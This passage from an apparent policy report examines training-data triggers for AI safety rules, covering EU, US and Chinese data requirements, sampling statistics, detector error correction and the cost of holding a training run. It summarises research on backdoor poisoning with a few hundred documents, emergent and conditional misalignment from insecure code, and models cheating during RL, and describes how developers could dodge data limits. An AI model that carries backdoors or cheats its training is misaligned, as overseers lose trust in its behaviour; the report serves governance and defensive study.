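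The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers list their main public datasets and the most heavily used tenth of the web domains they collected from, and they give the amount of text as a range. One range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two developers could report the same range even if one trained its model on thousands of times more text than the other.

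On synthetic data, the template is more useful than AB 2013. A developer that generated or commissioned such data for training must name any general-purpose models on the market that wrote it and describe any others, including its own unreleased models. This gives outsiders part of the lineage they would need to trace a flaw inherited from an earlier model, but not the share of the training data that is synthetic. This part of the template also doesn't cover model-written pages in a web crawl, and the developer in the invented run would probably list its purchased textbook passages as a third-party dataset instead.

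The AI Act requires developers to keep fuller records for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The records cover where the data came from, how the developer cleaned and filtered them, and what it did to detect unsuitable sources. They are available to the AI Office on request but not to the public. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

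Neither regime sets a level of synthetic, harmful or defective data at which anyone must act. Both mainly serve copyright holders, users and people whose personal information may be in the data. They would help with a data trigger only indirectly, because a developer that must document its sources will already have some of the records that a provenance rule needs.

### Data as a reason for closer scrutiny

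The AI Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk". These include testing for dangerous abilities, reducing the risks found, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include "the quality or size of the data set", the number of parameters, test results and the number of users.

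Annex XIII gives no figure for the quality or size of the dataset. It also treats good data as a reason for more concern, because a large, high-quality dataset suggests a capable model. A developer that cleaned its data thoroughly could therefore look more in need of scrutiny. That is reasonable for a rule about capability, but a trigger meant to catch poisoned text or faulty tasks would need to treat bad data as the reason for concern.

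The Commission makes the designation, sometimes after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can later restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market, but the Annex XIII criteria give it no power to halt a training run. The practical effect of these criteria is hard to isolate because the largest models cross the compute threshold anyway.

#### The revoked American rule on biological data

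President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a compute threshold that depended on the training data. Developers had to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic codes of organisms or the structure of proteins. At the processor speed that Heim and Koessler use, about 530 A100 processors could perform 10²³ operations in a week, while 10²⁶ would require about 530,000.

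The lower threshold reflected the worry that a specialised model could help design a dangerous pathogen while still much smaller than a general chatbot. It also applied to existing models. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of AI models, noted in mid-2024 that no model had yet passed the general threshold. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, released that June, had used about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the biological threshold.

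The order did not define "primarily", so a developer could dilute biological data with other data, much as they could dilute poisoned documents under a percentage limit. Suppose a developer adds a trillion tokens of biological sequences to the 10 trillion tokens in the invented run. Sequences then make up about 9 per cent of the mix, so only the general threshold applies, but the model has trained on more biological data than ESM3, which used about 771 billion tokens. A rule could close this gap by considering the number of biological tokens as well as their share.

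Developers had to describe their training plans, security measures and safety test results, but they did not need permission to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised its detailed reporting rule, so there is little evidence of what the lower threshold achieved. California's law on catastrophic AI risk, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but has no lower one for biological data.

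#### How a developer complies

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets both the California act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It sorts models into risk tiers by their capabilities in cyberattacks, weapons development and escape from human control. It sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI's approach is still exploratory and may rely more on monitoring after release than on testing before it. The framework treats training data as an asset to protect from theft, and no property of the data moves a model to a higher tier. A developer can evidently comply with the main safety laws in California and Europe without a trigger based on training data.

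OpenAI's framework allows for lighter tests between full assessments, for instance when the company has reason to believe a model's risk has materially changed. A large change in the training mix could be such a reason, but the framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI.

### China's limits on what may enter training

The clearest official data trigger is in China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), which the national standards committee TC260 published in February 2024. The document supports China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI, which require some public services to pass a security assessment. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, it gave that assessment a clear standard.

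The document's main measure is the share of "illegal and unhealthy information", which covers 29 kinds of content. Some would count as harmful in most countries, such as privacy violations, ethnic hatred and the promotion of terrorism. Others are political, such as content that harms the image of the state. TC260 also tells developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help to create biological weapons, but the 29 categories don't explicitly include these dangers. The share is therefore a much better measure of compliance with China's content rules than of catastrophic risk.

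#### The checks step by step

A developer assesses each source before collecting from it, and may not collect it if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or unhealthy. The developer checks again after collection and may not train on a source that is then over 5 per cent. There is no exception for sources that filtering could clean, so a forum with 6 per cent prohibited posts is excluded even if a program could find and delete nearly all of them.

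The developer must also hold a licence for any open dataset, collection records for any data it gathered itself, and a contract for any data it bought. If a seller can't vouch for the source, quality and security of its data, the developer may not use that data. This trigger depends on provenance and has no percentage threshold.

Developers then filter the accepted data using keywords, classification models and human checks to remove all remaining illegal and unhealthy information. The keyword list should contain at least 10,000 entries, and staff should update it weekly.

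Finally, the developer tests random samples from the whole body of training data. People examine at least 4,000 items, and at least 96 per cent of them must be free of the listed risks. Programs examine at least 10 per cent of all the data, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must pass. These tests add two categories to the 29, for content that is badly inaccurate or useless in sensitive services such as medical advice.

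The source test removes the worst suppliers, and the final test shows whether the filter worked. If every source contained 4.5 per cent prohibited material, each would pass the 5 per cent source test. But if the developer skipped the filter, about 180 of the 4,000 items in the final test would contain prohibited material, which is over the limit of 160. How reliably 4,000 items can show whether the filter worked depends on how close the true rate is to the limit.

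Under one rule, a reviewer samples each batch of training examples that people have written or labelled. A batch with inaccurate examples goes back for relabelling, but a single piece of illegal or unhealthy content invalidates the whole batch. This resembles the case for holding a training run over one deliberately planted document, since a bad item from a small, controlled process gives more reason to doubt the items around it than a bad page from the open web does.

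#### Who measures and what a failure means

The developer can carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it does the work itself, at least three senior people must sign the report: the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. The developer submits the report when it files the service with the authorities.

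A failed test does not automatically block the service. The report marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and its overall conclusion can be that the developer has only partly met the requirements. A developer can also argue that a different measure achieves the same safety effect. The authority that receives the filing then decides how to respond.

The source test applies before training and can keep data out of a run. The test of the whole dataset is part of a report that the authorities see only when the developer wants to offer the service, which may be after the run has finished. Both tests apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so neither covers a model for internal use.

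### What the 2025 standard keeps

A national standard with the same title took effect on 1 November 2025. It is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, from China's market regulator, SAMR. The "GB/T" prefix means the standard is recommended, not compulsory, although its introduction gives it a role in the filing and testing of services that can shape public opinion.

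The new standard keeps the rule on invalid batches. It also keeps the 5 per cent limit before and after collection, and now requires developers to measure it by random sampling. The 96 and 98 per cent pass rates have moved to an appendix of reference methods and now apply separately to text, images, audio and video, so a developer could no longer offset a poor image collection with a large amount of clean text. The requirement that 90 per cent of the model's own answers be free of listed risks is in the main text, which makes the test of the model's behaviour firmer than the test of its training data.

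SAMR's 2025 standard also defines a source as a domain name, a data supplier, an open dataset "or the like", and the choice between these can change the result. For example, an open dataset might draw equally on 100 websites, 3 of which contain only prohibited material. If the whole dataset counts as one source, it is 3 per cent prohibited and passes. If each website counts as a source, those three fail and the developer must leave them out. The second reading is stricter and more useful, because it identifies the material to remove.

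An assessor following the appendix checks the 5 per cent rule by reading at least a tenth of the developer's own source records, to see the share of prohibited content recorded for each source and what the developer did about sources over the limit. This confirms that the developer applied the rule to the recorded shares, but it would not reveal that a classifier had missed most of the prohibited content. The separate sampling of the filtered data might reveal this, if people examine the items.

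Developers must also check their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by further training. This is sensible, because a 5 per cent limit gives no protection against the few hundred poisoned documents that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

#### A companion standard on provenance

A second standard, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect on the same day and covers only data for pre-training and fine-tuning. SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025) applies to developers' self-assessments and to assessments by outside bodies. Developers must attach source information, such as web addresses and dataset names, to the data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. They must also raise an alert and respond when they detect a risk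 in the data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standard*.

SAMR's draft *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024) went into more detail on synthetic data. For each model-written example used in fine-tuning, the developer would record which model and version produced it and when. The developer would also take special care to find and remove prohibited content in this data. The records would help someone trace a trait that passed from one model to another. Filtering would not stop the trait from passing through lists of numbers written by a biased teacher model, because those lists contain no prohibited content.

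#### Whether the limits work

There is little public evidence on the effect of the Chinese limits. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the 2025 standard, considers it unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models quickly. Neither version of the standard explains why the limit is 5 per cent. In Friedrich and colleagues' image experiments, a 5 per cent limit would not have prevented most of the damage. Text models may respond differently, and the Chinese limit applies before filtering, so the share that reaches the model should be lower.

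Precise limits have known drawbacks. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles, such as a duty to develop AI safely. Specific rules are easier to enforce and make developers' obligations clearer, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding specific rules as regulators learn more. They reason that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.

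On that view, a legal limit on the share of synthetic training data would be premature, but a ban on letting graders see the chain of thought could already be a specific rule, because a program can check it.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Who measures | Who checks | Power over a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | In force | Developer | No named regulator | None |
| EU summary of training content | In force, with fines possible | Developer | AI Office | None |
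| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | In force | Commission | Commission, with scientific panel | None; adds duties for the model |
| US biological data threshold | Revoked | Developer | Commerce Department | None; reporting only |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | In force as a recommended standard | Developer or outside assessor | Authority that receives the filing | Keeps sources over 5 per cent out |

### Proposals that go further

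#### Controls on dangerous data

A proposal published in *Science* in February 2026 would sort biological data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels". Most data would stay open to everyone, with tighter access controls for the small part that could teach a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, such as measurements linking a virus's genes to how easily it spreads. *Deep Ignorance* gives this some support, since it found that models trained without hazardous biology were hard to retrain on it. The trigger would be a developer's request for the data, so the controls could keep hazardous data out of a training run without anyone having to stop the run. They would not restrict copies that are already public.

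*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) suggests that anyone who publishes a dangerous document should embed a unique string of characters in it, called a canary token, and register the token with a regulator. The regulator would privately share the token with AI developers, who would have to search their training data for it and exclude anything that contained it. The search is simple and needs no judgement about content, but it misses copies made without the token and paraphrases generated by a model.

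#### Compulsory reports on datasets

Hausenloy and colleagues also propose requiring developers to report their pre-training and fine-tuning datasets to a government auditor. The reports would cover each dataset's size, sources and composition, the filtering methods, and any significant change in practice. Companies that sell data would have to report too. To spare smaller firms, the requirement would at first apply only to developers whose training costs exceeded a set amount, so spending would determine which developers' data the auditor examines.

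This proposal would go beyond the EU's rules, under which the AI Office gets a developer's records only by requesting them. A separate proposal in the same paper would require developers to filter their training data. Government agencies would set the criteria, and auditors would test whether developers had applied them properly. Neither proposal specifies a measurement that would halt a run. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that governments would need far more technical expertise to evaluate such reports, and that people disagree about which content is harmful. Racist text, for instance, may help a model learn to recognise racism.

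Synthetic data would remain a gap. Companies usually add safeguards on a model's output after pre-training, so an unfinished internal version could write hazardous training text that the released version would refuse to produce. A regulator that tested only the released model would not learn that the earlier version could do this.

#### METR's template for smaller developers

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy that companies that trail the leading developers can adapt. It lets a company use light, inexpensive checks as long as its models score below set levels on general ability and in tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research, and nobody has specially trained them on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, stricter "Frontier Measures" take effect.

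The condition on chemical and biological data is a data trigger, because the company must act on it even if the model does badly in every test. That makes sense for specialised models, since one trained on protein sequences might fail a general knowledge test and still be useful for designing a toxin. The template compares the amount of biological data with the amount in a typical language model's training data, and gives no percentage.

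Under the stricter measures, the company may not develop a model beyond what its safety case allows, and both an internal committee and an outside organisation must approve that safety case. The company must also stop development if it can't confirm, within four weeks of starting its capability evaluation, that its security is adequate. A property of the data can therefore lead to a halt, but only through these further checks.

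METR's draft template requires staff to notify the chief executive and the outside auditor when a model reaches one of the test scores, but not when it receives special training on biological data. Likewise, only the scores trigger the first full capability evaluation. A company adopting the template would need to add the data condition in both places, or the stricter measures could take effect without anyone being told.

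#### Approval of the training plan

*Certified Safe* proposes the strongest control, modelled on aircraft certification. Before using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, a developer would need authorisation from a new federal agency. The application would specify the training data in full, along with the model's design, a timetable, the safety measures, and predictions of the model's abilities at several checkpoints. A board of independent experts and agency officials would review it.

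During the run, the agency would inspect the developer and check that the scale, data and operations matched the authorisation. Most of the proposed scrutiny concerns the predicted abilities, and the proposal sets no limit on any kind of data. But the approved plan can serve as the threshold. In the invented run, an inspector who didn't know what share of synthetic data is harmful could still have challenged the decision to repeat the textbook passages, simply because the agency had approved a different mix.

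The method is less suited to reinforcement learning, because nobody can specify the model's attempts in advance. A developer can list its environments and graders in an application, and an inspector can check whether it later adds others. The agency would also have to approve a procedure for monitoring the model's attempts, including what the developer must do when the model starts to cheat.

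## Setting a threshold: sampling, errors and the cost of a wrong decision

China's regulators published no reason for limiting prohibited material to 5 per cent of a source, and METR's template gives no figure for biological data. To justify a number, a developer would have to know how far off its measurement could be, how often a reading over the limit means real harm, and what it would lose from a false alarm or a missed problem. Factories and epidemiologists already use standard statistical methods for much of this.

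Suppose a developer wants to add a purchased collection of a billion web documents to its pre-training data. Its rule requires a hold if more than 15 per cent of the documents are synthetic, and the developer also wants to know whether anyone has planted poisoned ones. The true synthetic share is 10 per cent, but the developer doesn't know this. The numbers are illustrative, except where a source is named.

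### What a sample can find

Staff can't read a billion documents, so they draw 4,000 at random. If a fraction p of the collection has some defect, each draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and the chance that all n draws miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For a common defect this chance is practically zero, and the sample also measures the share well. If 5 per cent of documents are defective, 95 per cent of such samples will give a reading within this distance of the truth:

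1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 4,000) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points

The size of the collection barely affects this margin, so 4,000 documents are as informative about a billion as about a million.

Random sampling is unlikely to find a small number of poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 were enough to create a backdoor. If an attacker has planted that many, p is 0.00000025, and a sample of 4,000 has about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing even one. For a 95 per cent chance, staff would need to draw about 12 million documents. At a minute each, that would take one full-time reader about a century, and the reader would still have to recognise the poison. A clean sample of 4,000 shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about 0.075 per cent of the documents, or 750,000, are defective. A developer worried about planted documents therefore has to search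 the whole collection with software or rely on knowing where it came from.

Samples are also unreliable when the true fault rate is near the limit. For example, a rule might pass a set of RL environments if a sample of 500 contains no more than 25 faulty ones (5 per cent). A set with 6 per cent faults would pass about one time in five, and a set with 4 per cent would fail about one time in ten. With a sample of 100 and a limit of 5 faults, the set with 6 per cent faults would pass 44 per cent of the time, and the set with 4 per cent would fail 21 per cent of the time.

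Manufacturers deal with this by setting two defect rates. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, explains to American military testers that the planner first chooses a rate that should pass and a higher one that should fail, then decides how often the test may be wrong at each. These choices determine the sample size. To pass a product with 10 per cent defects and reject one with 20 per cent, with at most a 10 per cent chance of error either way, testers need 86 items and can accept up to 12 failures.

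When a test sets only one defect level, either the producer or the customer carries most of the risk. In one of Truett's examples, the requirement is at most 10 per cent defects, and testers check 50 items and allow 2 failures. A supplier with a true defect rate of 5 per cent, half the limit, would pass only 54 per cent of the time. A data trigger with two levels would leave a middle band in which staff draw a larger sample before anyone decides on a hold.

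### Correcting for detector errors

So far the example has assumed that whoever examines a document classifies it correctly. Suppose instead that a program labels documents as synthetic or human-written. It recognises 80 per cent of the synthetic ones (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 per cent of the human-written ones (its specificity). Its reading will combine the synthetic documents it catches with the human-written ones it wrongly flags:

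reading = sensitivity × share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share)

If the true share is 10 per cent, the program reports 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17, or 17 per cent. The run goes on hold although the collection is well under the limit, and more than half of the flagged documents are human-written.

Solving the equation for the share gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

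share = (reading + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the correction gives 0.07 / 0.7, or 10 per cent, which is the right answer. But if the developer believed that the program's specificity was 95 per cent, the same reading would give 0.12 / 0.75, or 16 per cent, and the hold would stand. The correction can also give an impossible negative share. A reading of 8 per cent with a specificity of 90 per cent, for example, gives minus 3 per cent. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) names negative results as one of two problems with the correction. The other is that the usual version treats the test's accuracy as certain, although researchers always have to estimate it from data.

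Uncertainty about a test's accuracy can make the standard error of an estimate larger than the estimate itself. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3 per cent) tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating the test's specificity on only 32 women without the virus.

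The same thing happens in the invented case. If the developer checked its program on 200 documents known to be synthetic and 200 known to be human-written, the corrected estimate of 10 per cent has a margin of error of about 5.7 points either way, so the true share could be just over the 15 per cent limit. Running the program on all one billion documents, instead of a sample of 4,000, would reduce the margin only to 5.4 points. Keeping the same sample but checking the program on 5,000 human-written documents would reduce it to 2.1 points.

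#### Errors on real web pages

A detector's published accuracy may not hold for the data a developer has. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran an open detector from Pangram on 5.1 million web pages. They had set it to flag only 1 per cent of human-written text in a standard collection. On pages published before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web, it flagged 4.5 per cent of pages in English only and 28.5 per cent of those in English and another language. The errors clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector.

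A collection of bilingual pages with no synthetic text could therefore appear to be 28.5 per cent synthetic. If the developer corrected this figure using the advertised 1 per cent error rate, it would get about 38 per cent, which is even further from the true figure of zero.

The detector's sensitivity was also easy to overstate. On English text written entirely by a model, it was 0.899 when the test included material that overlapped with the detector's training data, but 0.725 when the researchers excluded that material. On text in other languages it was only 0.363. After correcting for both kinds of error, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 per cent of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. This share of pages would not translate directly into a share of tokens.

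A developer can estimate how often its detector raises false alarms by running it on the part of its own data that predates modern language models and treating every flag as an error. No comparable method exists for estimating how much AI-written text the detector misses. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), for instance, could not estimate misses because nobody knew which applicants had used AI. The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on what counts as a flag. When the researchers in that study included essays that the detector GPTZero labelled "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts, false alarms increased about tenfold.

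Requiring two different detectors to flag a text reduces false alarms. Visokay and colleagues' two detectors made largely unrelated errors on human writing, and only about 0.3 per cent of the English pages from before 2022 were flagged by both. But this requirement also increases misses, since the second detector caught 34 per cent of texts that people and models had written together, compared with 94 per cent for the first.

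### How many alarms are real

An accurate measurement of the synthetic share still doesn't establish that the mix is harmful. Suppose that 5 of every 100 mixes would make the finished model noticeably more dangerous, and that the trigger catches 80 per cent of these and flags 10 per cent of the rest. (The rates match the detector's, but they now concern harm from whole mixes.)

| | Harmful mixes | Harmless mixes | Total |
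|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Trigger stays silent | 1 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Only 4 of the 13.5 alarms, about 30 per cent, are real. The trigger misses one harmful mix, so about 1.2 per cent of the mixes it clears are harmful. If only 1 in 100 mixes were harmful, about 7 per cent of alarms would be real, even with an equally accurate trigger.

A second check helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. If such a check has the same error rates and also flags the mix, the probability of harm rises from 30 to about 77 per cent. A second check that relies on the same classifier or keyword list as the first would add much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

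### When a hold is worth its cost

Whether a 30 per cent chance of harm justifies a hold depends on what each mistake costs. Let P be the probability that the mix is harmful, L the loss if a harmful mix goes into training, C the cost of the delay, and r the part of the loss that a hold averts. Without a hold, the expected loss is PL. With a hold, the developer always pays C and still suffers the part of the loss that the hold fails to avert, so the expected total is C + P(1 − r)L. The hold is cheaper when

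P > C / (rL)

Suppose a harmful data mix would cost $100 million in retraining, lost sales and harm to users. Holding the run for review leaves processors idle for two weeks, which costs $8 million, and averts 80 per cent of the loss on average, because reviewers sometimes clear a bad mix. The developer should then hold the run when the probability of harm exceeds 8 / (0.8 × 100), or 10 per cent. If an alarm raises the probability to 30 per cent, the developer should hold the run.

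Over 100 mixes, the developer would lose $500 million without a trigger. With the trigger, it would spend $108 million on holds and lose $80 million on the four harmful mixes caught and $100 million on the one missed, a total of $288 million. The trigger is well worth having even though 70 per cent of its alarms are false. Holding every mix would cost $900 million in delays and remaining harm.

Different responses have different thresholds because they differ in C and r:

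| Response | Cost (C) | Part of the loss averted (r) | Justified when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review while training goes on | $1 million | 0.5 | 2% |
| Hold before the run | $8 million | 0.8 | 10% |
| Halt with rollback | $40 million | 0.8 | 50% |

These figures compare each response with doing nothing, but the developer may also have to choose between a review and a hold. A hold costs $7 million more than a review and averts a further 0.3 of the loss, so it is the better choice only when the probability exceeds 7 / (0.3 × 100), or 23 per cent. At 15 per cent, the developer should review the data and let training proceed. A single alarm at 30 per cent would not justify halting a run already under way, but an alarm confirmed by a second, independent check would.

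In the same example, the trigger would be useless if the possible loss were $10 billion. The threshold for a hold would then fall to 0.1 per cent, below the 1.2 per cent risk that remains when the trigger does not fire, so the developer should hold the run either way. The developer would need a better test, or a precaution applied to every run. The same is true of dangerous biological knowledge if one takes the worst outcomes seriously, which is a reason to filter such data routinely.

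The result also depends on whose losses count. A company pays the whole cost of a delay, but users and strangers may bear much of the harm. If the company bore only a quarter of the $100 million loss, its threshold for a hold would rise from 10 to 40 per cent, and it would ignore an alarm worth acting on for society as a whole.

A developer can lower the threshold by choosing a less disruptive response. After the security incidents of July 2026, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, then resumed most RL while some of those environments waited for manual review. Removing the suspect data may be even less disruptive, and if it has almost no downside, almost any suspicion justifies it. Goodfire reports that preference training on its corrected dataset improved performance about as much as training on the original, without weakening the model's refusals.

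### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula requires the probability of harm at each reading, which the example assumed. In practice, a developer would have to work it out from a dose curve, which relates the amount of some material in the training data to its effect on the model. For most hazards, nobody has measured one, and the few measured curves don't have convenient shapes.

#### Sudden jumps

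Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many facts the models memorised. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing when biographies made up 30 per cent of the mix or less, but recalled about 80 per cent of the facts when they made up 40 per cent. Training for longer did not make up for a low share. With biographies at 20 per cent, a model with 70 million parameters still remembered almost none after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

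This happens because a model has limited capacity and reduces its overall error most by storing whatever is most useful for prediction. Until the biographies are common enough, general web text is a better use of that capacity. The critical share falls predictably as the model grows, so a larger model could learn most of the biographies from a share at which its predecessor learned none.

With a curve like this, a limit just below the jump would work very well, but raising it slightly would make it useless. A developer that measured only at 10, 20 and 30 per cent would see a flat line and might conclude that the material was harmless. The finding doesn't apply to every hazard. Poisoning needed only a tiny share of the data at every model size tested, probably because one simple response to a cue takes up far less capacity than hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts.

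#### More harmful data, less harm

Weighting bad examples by how harmful they look can misjudge which ones will cause the most general misbehaviour. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with four kinds of bad training data, rated for how openly harmful they were. Insecure code, the least openly harmful, caused hardly any general misbehaviour. Bad medical advice came next in the ratings and caused the most, at 21.7 per cent. Risky financial advice produced 13.9 per cent, and advice on extreme sports, the most openly harmful, produced 6.4 per cent. A trigger that gave the most weight to the most openly harmful text would have ranked the medical advice third.

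#### Good data that hides the effect of bad data

The formula also treats each mix as having one effect, which a test can measure. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the effect can depend on the wording of the test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers, then asked the models the open-ended questions that researchers usually use to detect emergent misalignment. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The researchers then added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the training examples.

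| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, with the coding instruction | GPT-4.1, with the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Models trained with only 5 per cent insecure code still showed some misalignment under this instruction. A limit based on the usual questions would permit almost any amount of insecure code, while one based on the modified questions might permit none. The OpenAI team that saw misalignment only at 75 per cent insecure code may have missed it at lower percentages for the same reason.

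Besides diluting the bad examples, the good examples in these mixtures apparently taught the model to confine its bad behaviour to situations that resembled the bad data. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions normally but gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Adding up the separate effects of each data source would not predict this.

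On individual questions, the rate of misaligned answers could even fall as the share of insecure code in the training data rose. This happened over part of the range when someone offered to grant GPT-4o a wish. The researchers trained six models at each of three shares to rule out chance.

Repairs, like tests, can miss some misbehavior. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good answers passed the usual questions, but they still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the code. A developer that estimated r from the usual questions would therefore overestimate how much of the harm its remedy averted.

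### Getting under the limit

Once a limit exists, a team that is behind schedule can change the measured figure without changing the data much. In the earlier invented run, 3 trillion of 11 trillion tokens were synthetic, and a 25 per cent limit forced a hold.

The simplest way to stay within the limit is to add human-written text. Another trillion tokens would lower the synthetic share to exactly 25 per cent, although the model would still see all the same synthetic text. Relabelling is cheaper. If the company that sold the textbook passages had used human-written outlines, the developer might classify the passages as edited human text, and the synthetic share would fall from 27 to 9 per cent.

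The developer could also split the run, training first on the original mix, which is 20 per cent synthetic, and then continuing from the resulting model in a second, shorter run on the textbook passages. If the rule covers only pre-training and the developer calls the second run fine-tuning, neither run needs a hold, even though the model has processed the same 11 trillion tokens. Moving data to a later stage may even strengthen its effect, as it did in Tice and colleagues' experiments.

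Suppliers can get around limits on individual sources in a similar way. TC260's standard defines a source loosely, so a supplier whose collection contains 8 per cent prohibited material could combine it with a clean collection of the same size. The combined collection would contain 4 per cent and pass the 5 per cent test.

Some of this can happen without any intent to deceive. A stock with 6 per cent faulty environments passes the 500-item test about one time in five. If a team draws a new sample after every failure, it has a 67 per cent chance of at least one pass in five attempts. Each new sample may have seemed justified. Trying several detectors and keeping the most favourable reading also raises the chance of a pass.

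A rule can close most of these gaps by counting tokens across all the training that a model and its predecessors received, whatever the stages are called. It should state amounts as well as shares, fix the definitions and the detector before anyone sees a result, and have someone outside the training team draw the sample. If a sample fails and a second is drawn, the two should count together. Even then, a team could stay within a limit on the quantity of bad data by using a smaller quantity when it has the most influence.

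### Fixed limits, approved baselines and trial runs

#### Fixed limits

A fixed limit is easy to understand and enforce, and it works well where the right number is zero, as with the number of graders that can see the chain of thought. It soon goes out of date when it applies to a share that changes with the outside world, such as the share of web pages with AI text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that this share has been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. At that rate, a typical crawl would rise from 24 per cent in August 2026 to above a limit of 25 per cent before the end of the year, even if the developer's choices stayed the same. The share also varied by type of website in August, from 5.8 per cent of pages on .gov addresses to 29.5 per cent on .com addresses, so a single limit would be lax for one source and strict for another.

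#### Change from an approved baseline

Alternatively, the developer can approve one mix in detail and require a new review if a later mix differs by more than a set amount, much as nuclear operators must assess changes to a plant. The rule might apply when any source's share moves by more than 3 percentage points, when a new source appears, or when a different model writes the synthetic text. In the invented run, repeating the textbook passages raised their share from 10 to 18 per cent, so the rule would have triggered a review even without a limit on synthetic data. This approach doesn't require a dose curve, because the developer reviews any unfamiliar mix whether or not anyone knows which level is harmful.

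Each new mix has to be compared with the last mix that reviewers approved in full. If it were compared only with the previous run's mix, a source could grow by 2 percentage points in each of ten runs and end up 20 points above its starting share without a review. A baseline can also be bad from the start. Anthropic's staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its production RL mix, which was the accepted mix at the time. A rule about changes in proportions would also miss poisoning, as a percentage limit does.

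A developer therefore also needs a way to decide whether a change matters. Re-examining the repaired task may be enough for an RL environment, but when the pre-training mix changes, training a model on the new mix is more informative than re-examining it.

#### Small trial runs

Data teams at large AI companies already train small models to compare possible data mixes, but the results depend on details that are easy to overlook. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a slight change in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, could reverse the ranking of two datasets.

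A simplified version of their argument considers one training step with learning rate η. The change in a model's error on test data is approximately

change = −ηa + ½η²b

where a measures how well the training data point the model in the right direction, and b how quickly the benefit fades as the step gets longer. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and b = 4, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and b = 1. With η = 0.01, A lowers the error by 0.0098 and B by about 0.0080, so A looks better. With η = 0.2, A lowers it by 0.12 and B by 0.14, so B does.

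Their remedy is to use a very small learning rate, so that the second term almost vanishes. They ranked 23 mixes with a 125-million-parameter model and compared the result with the ranking from a carefully tuned billion-parameter model. The two rankings differed greatly at a common learning rate, but their correlation exceeded 0.95 when the rate was at least 30 times smaller.

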